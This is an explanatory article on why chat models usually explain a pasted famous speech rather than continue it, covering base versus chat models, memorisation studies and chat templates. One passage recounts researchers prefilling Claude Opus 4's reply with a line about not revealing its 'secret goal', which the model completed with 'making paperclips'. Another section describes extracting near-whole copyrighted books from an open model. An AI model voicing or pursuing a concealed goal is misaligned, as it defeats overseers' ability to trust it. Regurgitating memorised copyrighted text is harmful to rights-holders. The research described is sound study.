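# Why chat models often answer a pasted famous speech instead of continuing it

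## What language models do with a pasted speech

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next piece of a text is. It writes by choosing one piece, adding it to the text and estimating again. One would therefore expect a model given the opening of a famous speech to produce the rest. The Gettysburg Address is a convenient test because it is short and copies of it are all over the web. Abraham Lincoln delivered it on November 19, 1863, at the dedication of a soldiers' cemetery in Pennsylvania.

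In September 2023 the blogger William Benzon typed the first six words of the Gettysburg Address, "Four score and seven years ago", into ChatGPT. The reply, which he printed in New Savanna's *Entry points into the memory stream* (2023), named the speech, gave its date and occasion, and explained that a score is twenty years, so Lincoln was referring to 1776, 87 years earlier. ChatGPT did not continue with "our fathers brought forth on this continent", even though its training had begun with predicting the next word and these words are among the most predictable in English. It was able to produce the text, since in another session of the same test it wrote out more than half of the address.

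### Base models and chat models

Distinguishing the stages of training explains part of this behavior. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research center, illustrates this with "Mary had a little lamb". Given "Mary", the model estimates how likely various next words are. The training program compares that estimate with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make "had" more likely. The process repeats with "Mary had" and continues through the corpus, which contains trillions of tokens for a large current model.

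A base model is one that has been through pre-training only. It continues the document that the prompt seems to belong to. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page listing officeholders might. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page, compares the base and chat versions of Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, on the same prompts. Given "List three causes of World War I.", the base version listed no causes and instead produced text like that on a homework-help site,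 with user names, ID numbers and time stamps from November 2013.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into a chat model, which is meant to take the assistant's part in a conversation and which developers often call an instruct model. It usually includes training on example responses and on judgments of which response is better. The chat version of Ministral treated the same prompts as requests and wrote answers with headings and numbered lists.

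A continuation carries on the pasted text as the same document, while an assistant-style response speaks to the user about the text or the request, for example by explaining, answering or asking a question. The quickest way to tell them apart is to look at where the output starts. If the prompt is "Four score and seven years ago", a continuation starts with "our fathers", whereas a reply that starts again from "Four score" is quoting the speech to somebody. Both may contain the same memorised text, meaning training text that a model can reproduce word for word from a suitable prompt.

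The two Ministral models did behave differently, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training because both the model and the prompt's layout changed. The New Mexico team gave the base version the bare prompt and gave the chat version the prompt inside a chat template, the fixed layout that marks where each speaker's message begins and ends. Most comparisons of this kind have the same problem, including everyday ones, since hardly anybody uses a chat model without its template. The distinction between base and chat models is also less sharp than it was. According to the RLHF Book slides, base models are becoming more flexible as developers change the mix of data in the earlier stages of training.

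### Twelve fragments of the Gettysburg Address

Benzon was interested in memory and wanted to know from which points in a text ChatGPT could retrieve the whole, and whether the grammar of the prompt mattered. He first pasted in the full address and asked whether ChatGPT recognised it. It did, though the reply described the complete speech as "the opening". He then entered twelve fragments, in three groups of four, using a new session for each fragment so that no earlier exchange could help.

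One group had four fragments that each opened a sentence, and ChatGPT named the Gettysburg Address in all four replies. Three replies explained the fragment, as the reply to "Four score and seven years ago" did. ChatGPT wrongly called both "Now we are engaged in a great civil war" and "It is for us the living" the opening of the address. It continued the speech only when given "But, in a larger sense, we can not dedicate". That reply began "Nor consecrate, nor hallow this ground", a slight rewording of Lincoln, and followed the speech to its last line. It then added a short paragraph saying what the words were and when Lincoln spoke them.

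This fragment breaks off in the middle of a thought, while "Four score and seven years ago" is familiar as a quotation on its own. That difference alone doesn't explain why this fragment drew a continuation, because "It is for us the living" also breaks off and it drew an explanation.

Phrases from inside a sentence gave more mixed results. ChatGPT correctly identified the source of "a new nation, conceived in Liberty" and quoted the sentence around it. For "to be dedicated here to the unfinished work" and "we take increased devotion", it named the right speech but quoted a passage from the end that does not contain the phrase. It treated "To dedicate a portion of that field" as ordinary English, explaining what setting aside part of a field means and giving five examples, including a community garden, a playground and a soccer pitch.

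The fragments in the last group cut across the grammar of the speech, and ChatGPT connected none of them with Lincoln. For "Liberty, and dedicated", it defined "liberty" and "dedicated". For "Long endure. We are" and "fought here have thus", it said the message seemed incomplete and asked for more context. For "In vain—that this", it explained "in vain" and made a similar request. In the last three sessions, Benzon then told ChatGPT that the fragment came from a very well-known speech, and each time it named the Gettysburg Address in its next reply. For "fought here have thus", it also quoted about half the speech, from the first line to the sentence that contains the fragment.

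ChatGPT answered six of the twelve fragments with an explanation that named the speech. It continued one fragment and then added an explanation, and its other five replies showed no sign of the speech. In a later discussion, *Notes on ChatGPT's "memory" for strings and for events*, Benzon concluded that identifying a text and locating a phrase within it seem to be separate operations. He compared the pattern to associative recall in people, where a part brings back the whole, but said this was speculative. Failure to recognise the text explains some, perhaps all, of the five replies that don't mention Lincoln, but it can't explain the six in which ChatGPT named the speech and discussed it instead of continuing it.

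These tests are a historical record of one product in one month, and Benzon tried each fragment only once, so they can't be used to estimate how often chat models respond in a given way. A chat model normally picks its tokens with some randomness, so a second try could have gone differently. Benzon saw this with another prompt, "Johnstown flood, 1889", which he entered twice on the same day. One reply described the events in order in seven numbered paragraphs, while the other was worded differently and had no numbered paragraphs.

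A chat model may recite a whole text even when it answers the prompt instead of continuing it, as his earlier test with Shakespeare shows. On July 31, 2023, he entered "To be or not to be". ChatGPT named the play, act and scene, announced the full quotation, gave Hamlet's soliloquy down to "Be all my sins remembered", and closed with a paragraph on what Hamlet is contemplating. Nearly the whole reply is recitation, but judged by where the output starts, it is still an assistant-style response, because ChatGPT restarts the soliloquy from "To be" and puts commentary before and after it.

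### Longer openings, with and without an instruction

Benzon's prompts were a few words long and came from texts that the model had largely memorised. A corpus linguistics project offers a way to check whether the same tendency appears with long, ordinary texts. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) set out to build collections of machine-written English and Czech that linguists could compare with human writing. They took 500 samples of published English from many genres, cut each after 500 words (about 670 tokens), and had language models write what came next. The remaining 1,500 or so words of each sample were the human comparison. They did the same with 676 Czech samples. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and ranged from davinci-002, a base model much like the original GPT-3, to GPT-4.5.

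The three linguists gave the base models only the opening, and the models continued it. For the chat models they added a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation. They write that without one, the chat models "tended to analyze, summarize, or answer questions about the source text". The prompt began "Please continue the text in the same manner and style", asked for at least five thousand words, and said that the text need not be factually correct as long as it fitted stylistically. For the Czech samples they used a version that named the language, and they wrote it in English because some models refused to comply with a Czech one.

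Milička and colleagues make this remark about their method. They did not set out to measure the behavior, and they give no rate, breakdown by model or sample outputs. The remark is still useful evidence because they worked with many models from several companies and used texts 500 words long. A model given a fragment such as "long endure. We are" might have too little to go on, but 500 words of a novel or a newspaper article leave little doubt about what a continuation would look like.

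One line of instruction was enough to change the behaviour. Under the continuation prompt, no chat model refused more than 0.8% of the English samples. However, the wording and position of the request mattered. In one part of the project, the linguists imitated ChatGPT's long system prompt. That prompt contains no request to continue, so they put the request next to the sample. When the request came before the 500-word sample, refusals were so frequent that the resulting corpus was about half the intended size. Putting it after the sample reduced refusals to about 7%.

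Even when chat models continued the text as asked, their output often still read like an assistant's. Many continuations opened with a preamble such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style:", which the linguists had to remove before analysis. The phrase "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million words in the machine-written English, mainly in text from the chat models, and never in the human originals. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a companion study by the same group, measured how closely each model's continuations kept to the style of the originals, and the base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. Chat models can therefore continue a text when asked, though perhaps not quite as a base model would.

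One model in the collection helps separate the effects of training from those of layout. OpenAI offered a version of GPT-3.5 that had been instruction-tuned (trained on examples of prompts and good responses) but ran in "completion mode", with no system prompt or conversation around the text. Milička and colleagues gave it the bare openings, as they did the base models, and it produced about a thousand words per English sample, with a refusal rate of 0.4%. Instruction tuning alone evidently does not make a model answer every text it is given. The comparison with the chat version of GPT-3.5 is loose, since OpenAI has not published how the two models' training differed.

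### Tests on models of 2026

The 2023 version of ChatGPT and the models in the Czech project are now old. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the hobbyist blog Austin’s Nerdy Things, examines a recent model more closely. In late July 2026, users had noticed that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered a nearly empty message with a whole essay or short story. The blogger had Claude run more than 1,300 trials through the programming interfaces developers use, and had a model from OpenAI check the analysis.

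One of the prompts was "The quick brown fo", the start of a typing practice sentence that almost everybody knows. In all 12 trials, Opus 5 replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. Benzon saw the same tendency in a model three years older. The comparison with a speech is imperfect, because a prompt that stops in the middle of a word looks like a transmission error, unlike "Four score and seven years ago".

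Opus 5 often continued unfinished text when it looked like part of a file. The blogger sent the first lines of the settings block found at the top of many web pages, ending with the word "post". Some replies began with "_id", completing the user's last word as "post_id", a plausible next setting. A bare line of three dashes, which marks a division in the same kind of file, produced invented documents in 7 to 10 trials out of 12 without a system prompt.

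A one-line system prompt stopped this completely when it described a conversation. When told that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, the model asked for clarification in all 24 trials. With "You are a helpful assistant." as the prompt, it still produced a document in 9 of 12 trials. The result is consistent with the Czech project, where chat models needed an added line of text before they would continue a passage instead of answering it.

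The same prompt can also produce a reply on one try and a continuation on another. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) describes sending Opus 5 the words "see the below —" in Anthropic's chat application. The model first replied that no file or text had arrived. When Nicholls pressed retry with the prompt unchanged, it wrote a short biography of a relative. Later tries produced scraps of mathematics, imaginary user messages and a story. Nicholls reports that the effect was largely confined to Opus 5 and the model before it, that it became hard to reproduce in Opus 5 after August 2, and that Anthropic had not commented on it. It was probably a short-lived defect, but it shows that a heavily post-trained model can still produce continuations without being asked to.

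### Candidate explanations

Chat models usually respond to a pasted text instead of continuing it, but ChatGPT continued one fragment of the Gettysburg Address to the end of the speech, and Opus 5 continued stray lines of formatting. Any explanation has to account for these exceptions as well as the usual behavior. Several causes could produce this pattern, and they are easy to confuse because they normally act together.

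The conversational format is the most mechanical explanation. A chat program wraps the pasted words in a layout that marks them as a finished message from a user, and a reply comes next in that layout. If the format were the only cause, removing it should bring the continuations back, as seems to have happened with GPT-3.5 in completion mode. Learned answering is a change in the model itself. Training on many examples in which a helpful response follows a prompt gives the model a strong habit of responding. If this explanation is right, the habit should show to some degree even where the layout is weak or missing. The two explanations are hard to test separately because the training examples normally come in the layout.

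Developers also train models on people's choices between responses. If raters preferred an explanation of "Four score and seven years ago" to a reply that just continued the speech, training would push the model towards explaining, even though both replies are correct. Neither Benzon's transcripts nor the Czech corpus can be used to test whether raters have this preference.

Another possibility is that the reply depends on an estimate of what the user wants. Someone who sends only six famous words might want the source, the meaning or the full text, and an explanation that names the speech meets several of these needs. If the reply depends on this estimate, small cues about purpose should change it a good deal. It did change that much when the linguists added a request to continue, but a habit of following instructions would also explain this. Benzon's hint about a well-known speech is weaker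 support because it may only have helped the model find the text.

Finally, companies limit how much existing text their models will recite, chiefly because of copyright. These limits may well matter for a recent song or novel, but they are a poor explanation of ChatGPT's response to "Four score and seven years ago". The Gettysburg Address is not under copyright, and ChatGPT wrote out most of it when Benzon entered a different line.

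## How a base model continues text it has memorised

In all of these explanations, continuation is the default from which a chat model departs. This default comes from the way pre-training scores a model, and base models are the best place to study it because no chat layout or later training interferes. A base model continues the document that the prompt most likely belongs to. For the opening of the Gettysburg Address, that document is usually the speech, but changes to the prompt can make it something else.

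### The next-token objective

The probability that a language model gives to a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, each of which takes into account all the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In pre-training, the loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the losses over a text add up to the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Reducing the loss therefore makes the training texts more probable.

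If a run of words occurs 1,000 times in the training data and the same token follows it 990 times, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 0.99, its actual share. Thousands of different words can follow "we are", so each has a small share. But nearly every document containing "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought forth" continues with Lincoln's next words, so the best prediction gives them a probability close to 1.

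The number of copies also matters because a model has far too few parameters to store its whole training corpus, and each training step changes those parameters only slightly. A sentence that occurs once contributes to one such change, which later text may undo. Thousands of copies of a speech push the parameters in the same direction thousands of times, until the model predicts the speech with little error.

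Even in a memorised speech, some words may stay uncertain. Five copies of the Gettysburg Address in Lincoln's handwriting survive, and they differ in small ways. Some have "upon this continent" where others have "on this continent". If the training data contains both versions, a well-trained model should divide its probability between "upon" and "on".

### Choosing the tokens

The program running the model needs a rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, a step called decoding. Under sampling, the program picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.9 comes up nine times in ten. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token.

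The difference is large for a long text. A passage of 250 tokens covers most of the Gettysburg Address. If the model gives the correct token the same probability at every position, the chance of sampling the exact passage is that probability raised to the power of 250.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of 50 exact tokens | Chance of 250 exact tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
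| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.5% | about 4 in a trillion |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 95% | 78% |

When each correct token in a 250-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model nearly always makes a mistake somewhere, while at 0.999 it usually recites the whole passage. Real probabilities are uneven, and one uncertain word can matter as much as all the others together. If 249 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and "on" and "upon" are equally likely for the remaining one, the chance of getting a given version exactly right falls from 78% to 39%.

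Greedy decoding would produce the exact passage every time in all three rows of the table, since a token with a probability of even 0.9 is always the likeliest. But it works only if the correct token ranks first at every position. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) prompted Pythia 12B, an open base model, with the first half of a 100-token passage from its training data. Greedy decoding matched the next 36 tokens. The correct token then ranked second, so greedy decoding selected a different token, and the output never returned to the original. Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step reproduced the whole second half with a probability of 16.2%.

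Small models are much less certain of famous speeches than assumed in the lower rows of the table. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and counted the first sentence of the Gettysburg Address among the texts the model had memorised. The average loss on the opening tokens of a set of memorised speeches was 0.15, or a typical probability of about 0.86 per token. At that probability, sampling would practically never give 250 correct tokens in a row, though greedy decoding still might.

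### How researchers test for memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual test. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix and prompts the model with the prefix. The suffix counts as memorised if the model reproduces it word for word under greedy decoding. Carlini and colleagues used suffixes of 50 tokens, about 25 words in their corpus. The length is a convention, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) applies the test with 16, 32 and 50 tokens on each side.

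This test gives a yes or a no, and Pythia's near miss would count as a no. Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed a probabilistic version that allows for repeated samples. If p is the chance of producing the exact suffix in one try, the chance of producing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 16.2%, a user would need about six tries on average, and 13 tries would give a chance of about 90%. A program can calculate p without sampling by running the complete passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of each suffix token given the tokens before it.

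A model can pass either version and fail the other. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.6 passes the greedy test, but its chance of sampling 50 of them in a row is about 8 in a trillion. Both versions also depend on the prompt, so a failure shows only that this prefix didn't make the model produce the text.

### What makes a model memorise

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of base models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model reproduced. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, which ranged from 2 to about 900. Longer prompts raised it too, and the largest model reproduced 33% of the continuations when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450. The researchers deliberately included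 many repeated passages, so these shares don't estimate the rate for the whole corpus.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models complete more passages only because they are better at guessing. They gave the same prompts to GPT-Neo and to GPT-2, an older family of models trained on different data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages correctly, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced must therefore have come from its own training data.

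That study relied on repetition already in the corpus, and texts that people copy often may differ from other texts in other ways. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting passages into the training data and randomly assigning how often each appeared, from 0 to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the training data. Smaller models trained with the passages only in the first quarter of pre-training no longer had them memorised at the end.

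All of these factors favour memorisation of the Gettysburg Address, since copies of it are numerous and presumably spread throughout a web corpus. Fame seems to help mainly by increasing the number of copies. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, the smaller models memorised both about equally well, and the larger ones memorised the popular books only slightly better.

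By contrast, base models rarely recite ordinary documents. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports a test in which models trained on a collection of Portuguese web pages were prompted with the first half of a document from it, and their greedy continuation was compared with the second half. In over 99% of cases, the longest exact match was six words or fewer. The models still continued the documents, but in different words. A base model thus generally continues the text it is given, and recites it when the text is familiar enough.

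### Whole books from a few words

Recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have memorised passages far longer than 50 tokens. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 of these models on 200 books. They prompted each model with 50 tokens, starting at every tenth character of each book, and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 0.87 per token.

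Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The largest exceptions came from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 43% of the text fell within passages that the model had at least an even chance of reproducing exactly. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, was 0.12%. Longer prompts again produced more of the memorised text. The researchers could extract about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800.

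Because a threshold of 0.1% may seem low, Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on books published after their training. In one of these, a novel, every passage except copyright notices and popular quotations fell below the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could reproduce only a few famous quotations from the book, including verses from the King James Bible and a passage from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. A model can evidently memorise a well-known part of a speech from quotations in many different documents.

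Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel, which is 304 pages long, by giving it only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They had the model generate 50 tokens at a time and fed its output back in as the next prompt, with one adjustment at the chapter breaks. They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. The Gettysburg Address is much shorter, and a modern base model of this size should easily recite it from the first line.

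### Reciting and reconstructing

A model can reproduce the rest of a text exactly without having stored it. For example, it can complete a list of the numbers from 301 to 350 even if it has never seen that list. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides the passages that Pythia models reproduce into three groups. A model recites text that occurs at least six times in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licenses. It reconstructs text that follows an obvious pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a rising series of numbers. It recollects the remaining passages, which are rare and follow no such pattern. Recitation was the most common of the three at every model size.

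The Gettysburg Address clearly belongs with recited text. English grammar doesn't require "our fathers" after "Four score and seven years ago", and a model that had never seen the speech would have little reason to predict those words. In practice, the distinction between recited and predictable text is less clear for a phrase like "of the people, by the people, for the people", because its rhythm makes the rest partly predictable once it has begun.

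Prashanth and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to recite memorised text when the prompt is unpredictable, probably because an odd phrase tends to have only one continuation. Lincoln's opening is an example, since few other writers count years in scores. A fragment made of common words, such as "we are", has many possible continuations even if the model has memorised the speech it comes from. Benzon's result is consistent with this, although he tested a chat model. ChatGPT connected the opening with Lincoln but did not connect "Long endure. We are" with him.

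Carlini and colleagues found that the chance of memorisation rose with the number of copies, up to hundreds, but Prashanth and colleagues found that copies beyond the first few hardly raised it. These findings are hard to reconcile, though Prashanth and colleagues studied models trained on a corpus with duplicate documents removed, which may explain some of the difference.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that recitation is a distinct process. Slonski compared memorised texts with similar texts that the model had not memorised, such as a memorised speech with an unmemorised one. The activity of a single unit in the tenth layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia distinguished memorised from unmemorised tokens with 99% accuracy. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit to a model's weights that strongly suppressed recitation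 but left the output coherent. The edit also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, so recitation is not completely separate from other abilities.

### When the likeliest document is not the speech

A prompt could usually come from more than one kind of document. The probability of the next token is in effect an average over these kinds, with more weight on those that fit the prompt better. Suppose that 95% of the documents containing "Four score and seven years ago" continue the speech and the rest only mention the phrase. The token "our" should then have a probability of at least 0.95. Greedy decoding would pick it every time, while sampling would pick another token up to 5% of the time. If the prompt included another line of the speech, the alternatives would be much less likely.

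A base model given the complete address has nothing left to recite. Developers join training documents into long sequences with an end-of-text token between them, as Wei and colleagues did, so the most likely token after "shall not perish from the earth" may be the one that ends the document. The model could also plausibly continue with Lincoln's name, the date, a footnote or the next speech in an anthology. The *Harry Potter* experiment indirectly supports this, because Llama 3.1 70B tended to produce an end-of-text token at the end of each chapter, even though the book continues. Cooper and colleagues had to replace this token with the next chapter's heading to keep the recitation going.

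A base model might also follow the complete speech with a paragraph on when and why Lincoln gave it, because many web pages do. That paragraph could look just like an explanation from a chat model, but it would still be a continuation of the page. Where the output starts does not distinguish the two, because a reply to the user would also start right after the speech. A better sign is whether the text is addressed to the person who pasted the speech, for instance with a question about what they want to know.

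A base model given an unfinished speech can also look like an assistant if the prompt is laid out like a school quiz. Suppose a page has the heading "American History Quiz", followed by "1. Four score and seven years ago" in quotation marks. The closing quotation mark makes "our fathers" an unlikely continuation. The next words are more likely to be a question about who said this, or a set of possible answers. If the phrase were the title of an encyclopedia entry, they would probably be a definition. A base model that explains the phrase in such a case is still continuing the document, not acting as an assistant. The base version of Ministral did this when it answered a history question with text from a homework-help site.

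The surrounding words can greatly affect how much memorised text a model reproduces. According to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 correctly continued "3.14159" for 25 digits under greedy decoding. When the prompt was "pi is 3.14159", it produced 799 correct digits, and adding the value of e before that raised the count to 824. The model had memorised the digits, but the bare number was a weaker cue.

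Labels matter less when the text is easy to recognise. Slonski put false descriptions in front of memorised speeches, attributing them to the wrong source or calling them "a random text", and the average loss stayed at about 0.15. Placing the speech in the middle of an unrelated book raised the loss to 0.66. It seems that the word "quiz" alone would have little effect, and that a quiz would have to change what normally follows the quotation, as the closing quotation mark does.

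It is harder to predict how a base model will continue a line that has been deliberately altered. If the prompt gives Lincoln's first line but ends with "a new railway" instead of "a new nation", the model could return to "conceived in Liberty" or continue the text as a parody. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that replaced one token at a time in a 50-token prompt with a random one. In some memorised paragraphs, replacing a single distinctive token caused errors in up to 45 of the next 50 tokens. On average, though, such changes affected memorised paragraphs less than others, and changes near the end of the prompt had the most effect. Slonski found that a model could also recover after an alteration. When a full stop was inserted after every ten words, the model predicted almost every word correctly except the one right after each stop.

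Repeated changes have a stronger effect than one slip because they are evidence of a different kind of document. When Slonski put five versions of a speech, each rewritten with synonyms, before the original, the model's average loss on the original rose from 0.15 to 0.92. The model had memorised the original wording, but the earlier versions suggested that another rewrite would follow.

A base model can also continue with memorised wording when the prompt calls for something else. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task called Memo Trap, in which the model is told to write a quotation ending in the word "heavy" and is then given "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct next word is "heavy" rather than the familiar "fonder". In most of the model families tested, larger models did worse, probably because they had memorised more sayings. A larger base model may therefore be more likely to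 return to Lincoln's words after an altered line, even when the prompt makes clear that the alteration is intentional.

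## How the chat format marks whose turn it is

A quiz heading or a closing quotation mark can lead a base model to treat Lincoln's opening as something other than the start of a speech. A chat program also adds text around the pasted words, because it always puts them inside a chat template, which the user usually doesn't see. The model receives the template and the words as one text.

### The same words as plain text and as a message

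*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) includes the chat template of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The template uses one marker to open each message and another to close it. The table shows what a model receives when somebody enters the first six words of the Gettysburg Address, with the markers described in words.

| Part of the input | Plain text | Qwen's chat template |
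|---|---|---|
| Before the pasted words | nothing | opening marker, the word "user", line break |
| The pasted words | Four score and seven years ago | Four score and seven years ago |
| After the pasted words | nothing | closing marker, line break, opening marker, the word "assistant", line break |
| Next token to predict | very probably "our" | the first token of the assistant's message |

The model estimates the probability of each possible next token in both cases, but the chat prompt gives it the pasted text inside a template instead of the text alone. The template breaks the memorised sequence by putting a closing marker after "ago", followed by a new speaker's label. Many first words are plausible when one person has just sent a famous line and another is about to answer.

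The template can make a continuation less likely, but it can't rule one out. People do finish each other's quotations, so a reply to "Four score and seven years ago" could still start with "our fathers brought forth". When Benzon entered "But, in a larger sense, we can not dedicate", ChatGPT continued the sentence in a new message.

The two markers are special tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that stand for a function instead of text. They mark the boundary unambiguously, which a blank line or a full stop could not do because a pasted speech may contain many of both. Some templates combine special tokens with ordinary words, and others use ordinary words alone. Gemma, Google's family of open models, marks the start and end of a turn with special tokens and labels the second speaker with the word "model". Vicuna, an early chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, labelled the speakers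 with the words "USER" and "ASSISTANT", each followed by a colon, and put a short description of the conversation at the start.

The closing marker also ends a reply. The model predicts it like any other token, and when it appears, the program stops generating and waits for the user. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, describes a similar arrangement. In the October 27 version, the application always sets each message's role, meaning who it comes from, and the model generates the content and a signal that ends its turn.

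### Whose message the model is writing

That version of the Model Spec says that language models can continue any input, but that OpenAI has fine-tuned its own models on inputs formatted as conversations. In these, "the model is only designed to play one participant, called the assistant". OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026, and it now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

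The 2025 sentence describes what the models are for, but a chat model can do more than that. In *Magpie* (2024), Xu and colleagues gave a chat model only the part of the template that comes before a user's words. The model then wrote a message like one a user might send, because a request was the most likely text at that point. The experiment shows that a chat model still predicts text after post-training, including text that belongs to the other speaker. The imaginary user messages that Nicholls got from Opus 5 may be an accidental case of the same thing.

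A developer can also write the start of the assistant's message for the model to continue. According to the Model Spec, developers may send "assistant" messages that the assistant did not generate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked the company's chat model Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They supplied the start of its response, which ended "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI, and later gave an ordinary answer to the question.

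Claude Opus 4 completed the broken-off sentence in the assistant's own unfinished message without commenting on it. When Opus 5 received "The quick brown fo" as a finished message from somebody else, it replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. Where the fragment appeared probably explains much of this difference, though the models and texts also differed.

The same reasoning gives three predictions for the Gettysburg Address, all with one chat model and one template:

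| Where "Four score and seven years ago" stands | Likely next words |
|---|---|
| In a user message with no closing marker yet | "our fathers", as the rest of the user's message |
| In a closed user message, with the assistant's message just opened | a reply, such as an explanation of the line |
| At the start of the assistant's own message | "our fathers", as the rest of the reply |

If the predictions are correct, the model would continue the speech in two of the three cases without any change to its parameters. Its usual explanation of the line would then depend on the closing marker, the new label, and what training has taught it to do after them. The prediction in the first row is the least certain, because a user might well stop after six words, so the model could predict the closing marker instead of "our".

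### Getting answers from a base model

A base model, which has only been through pre-training, has seen many texts in which speakers take turns, such as interviews, plays and forum threads. When such a text breaks off after a speaker's label, the natural continuation is what that speaker says next. If the text so far suggests that the speaker is a helpful assistant, the continuation should be a helpful answer. Marks and colleagues describe using this as the traditional way to make a "rudimentary" assistant from a base model. The developer writes a dialogue between a user and an assistant, inserts the real user's request and lets the model complete the assistant's turn.

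Before chat models were widely available, setting up the dialogue often took a lot of preparation. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Askell and colleagues, whose prompt contained fourteen conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. These examples don't change the model's parameters, but they are evidence about the kind of document it is continuing, and they make another helpful reply much more probable than an insult or a change of subject. Marks and colleagues stress that the model is still predicting text and that the prompt has only made helpful responses the most probable continuation.

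The same should hold for a famous line. Suppose a base model receives a transcript in which an assistant has answered several questions about history, and the user's next line is "Four score and seven years ago". A reply that names Lincoln would fit the transcript better than the rest of the speech, even if the model has memorised every word. That reply would be both a continuation and an assistant-style response, because the document being continued is a conversation with an assistant.

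Not every base model can follow a prompt written as a chat transcript. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) tested several models with a short prompt that introduced the text as a transcript of a conversation between a human and a very intelligent bot that always gave useful replies. The human then asked for a synonym for "bright", and the prompt ended with the bot's label. None of the four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's base model from 2019, gave a useful answer. The smallest wrote only empty speaker labels, the second smallest gave "bright" as a synonym for "bright", the third produced an emoticon, and the largest wrote question marks.

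Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a much newer model, gave a loose but clear attempt at an answer, offering "brightness" as a synonym for "illumination" and explaining the word. It then wrote the user's next turn, which repeated the question in slightly different words, and answered it again. A deployed assistant is supposed to stop after its first answer and wait for the user. Thomas's short script generated a set number of tokens, and the model produced the user's lines as well as the bot's because both belong in a transcript.

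The newer model did better with about 600 million parameters, fewer than the two largest versions of GPT-2, which have 774 million and about 1.6 billion, so size can't explain the improvement. Thomas suspects the training data made the difference. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while the Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, which may have included many transcripts. A single question with greedy decoding is weak evidence about any of these models, but the difference between the two generations is large.

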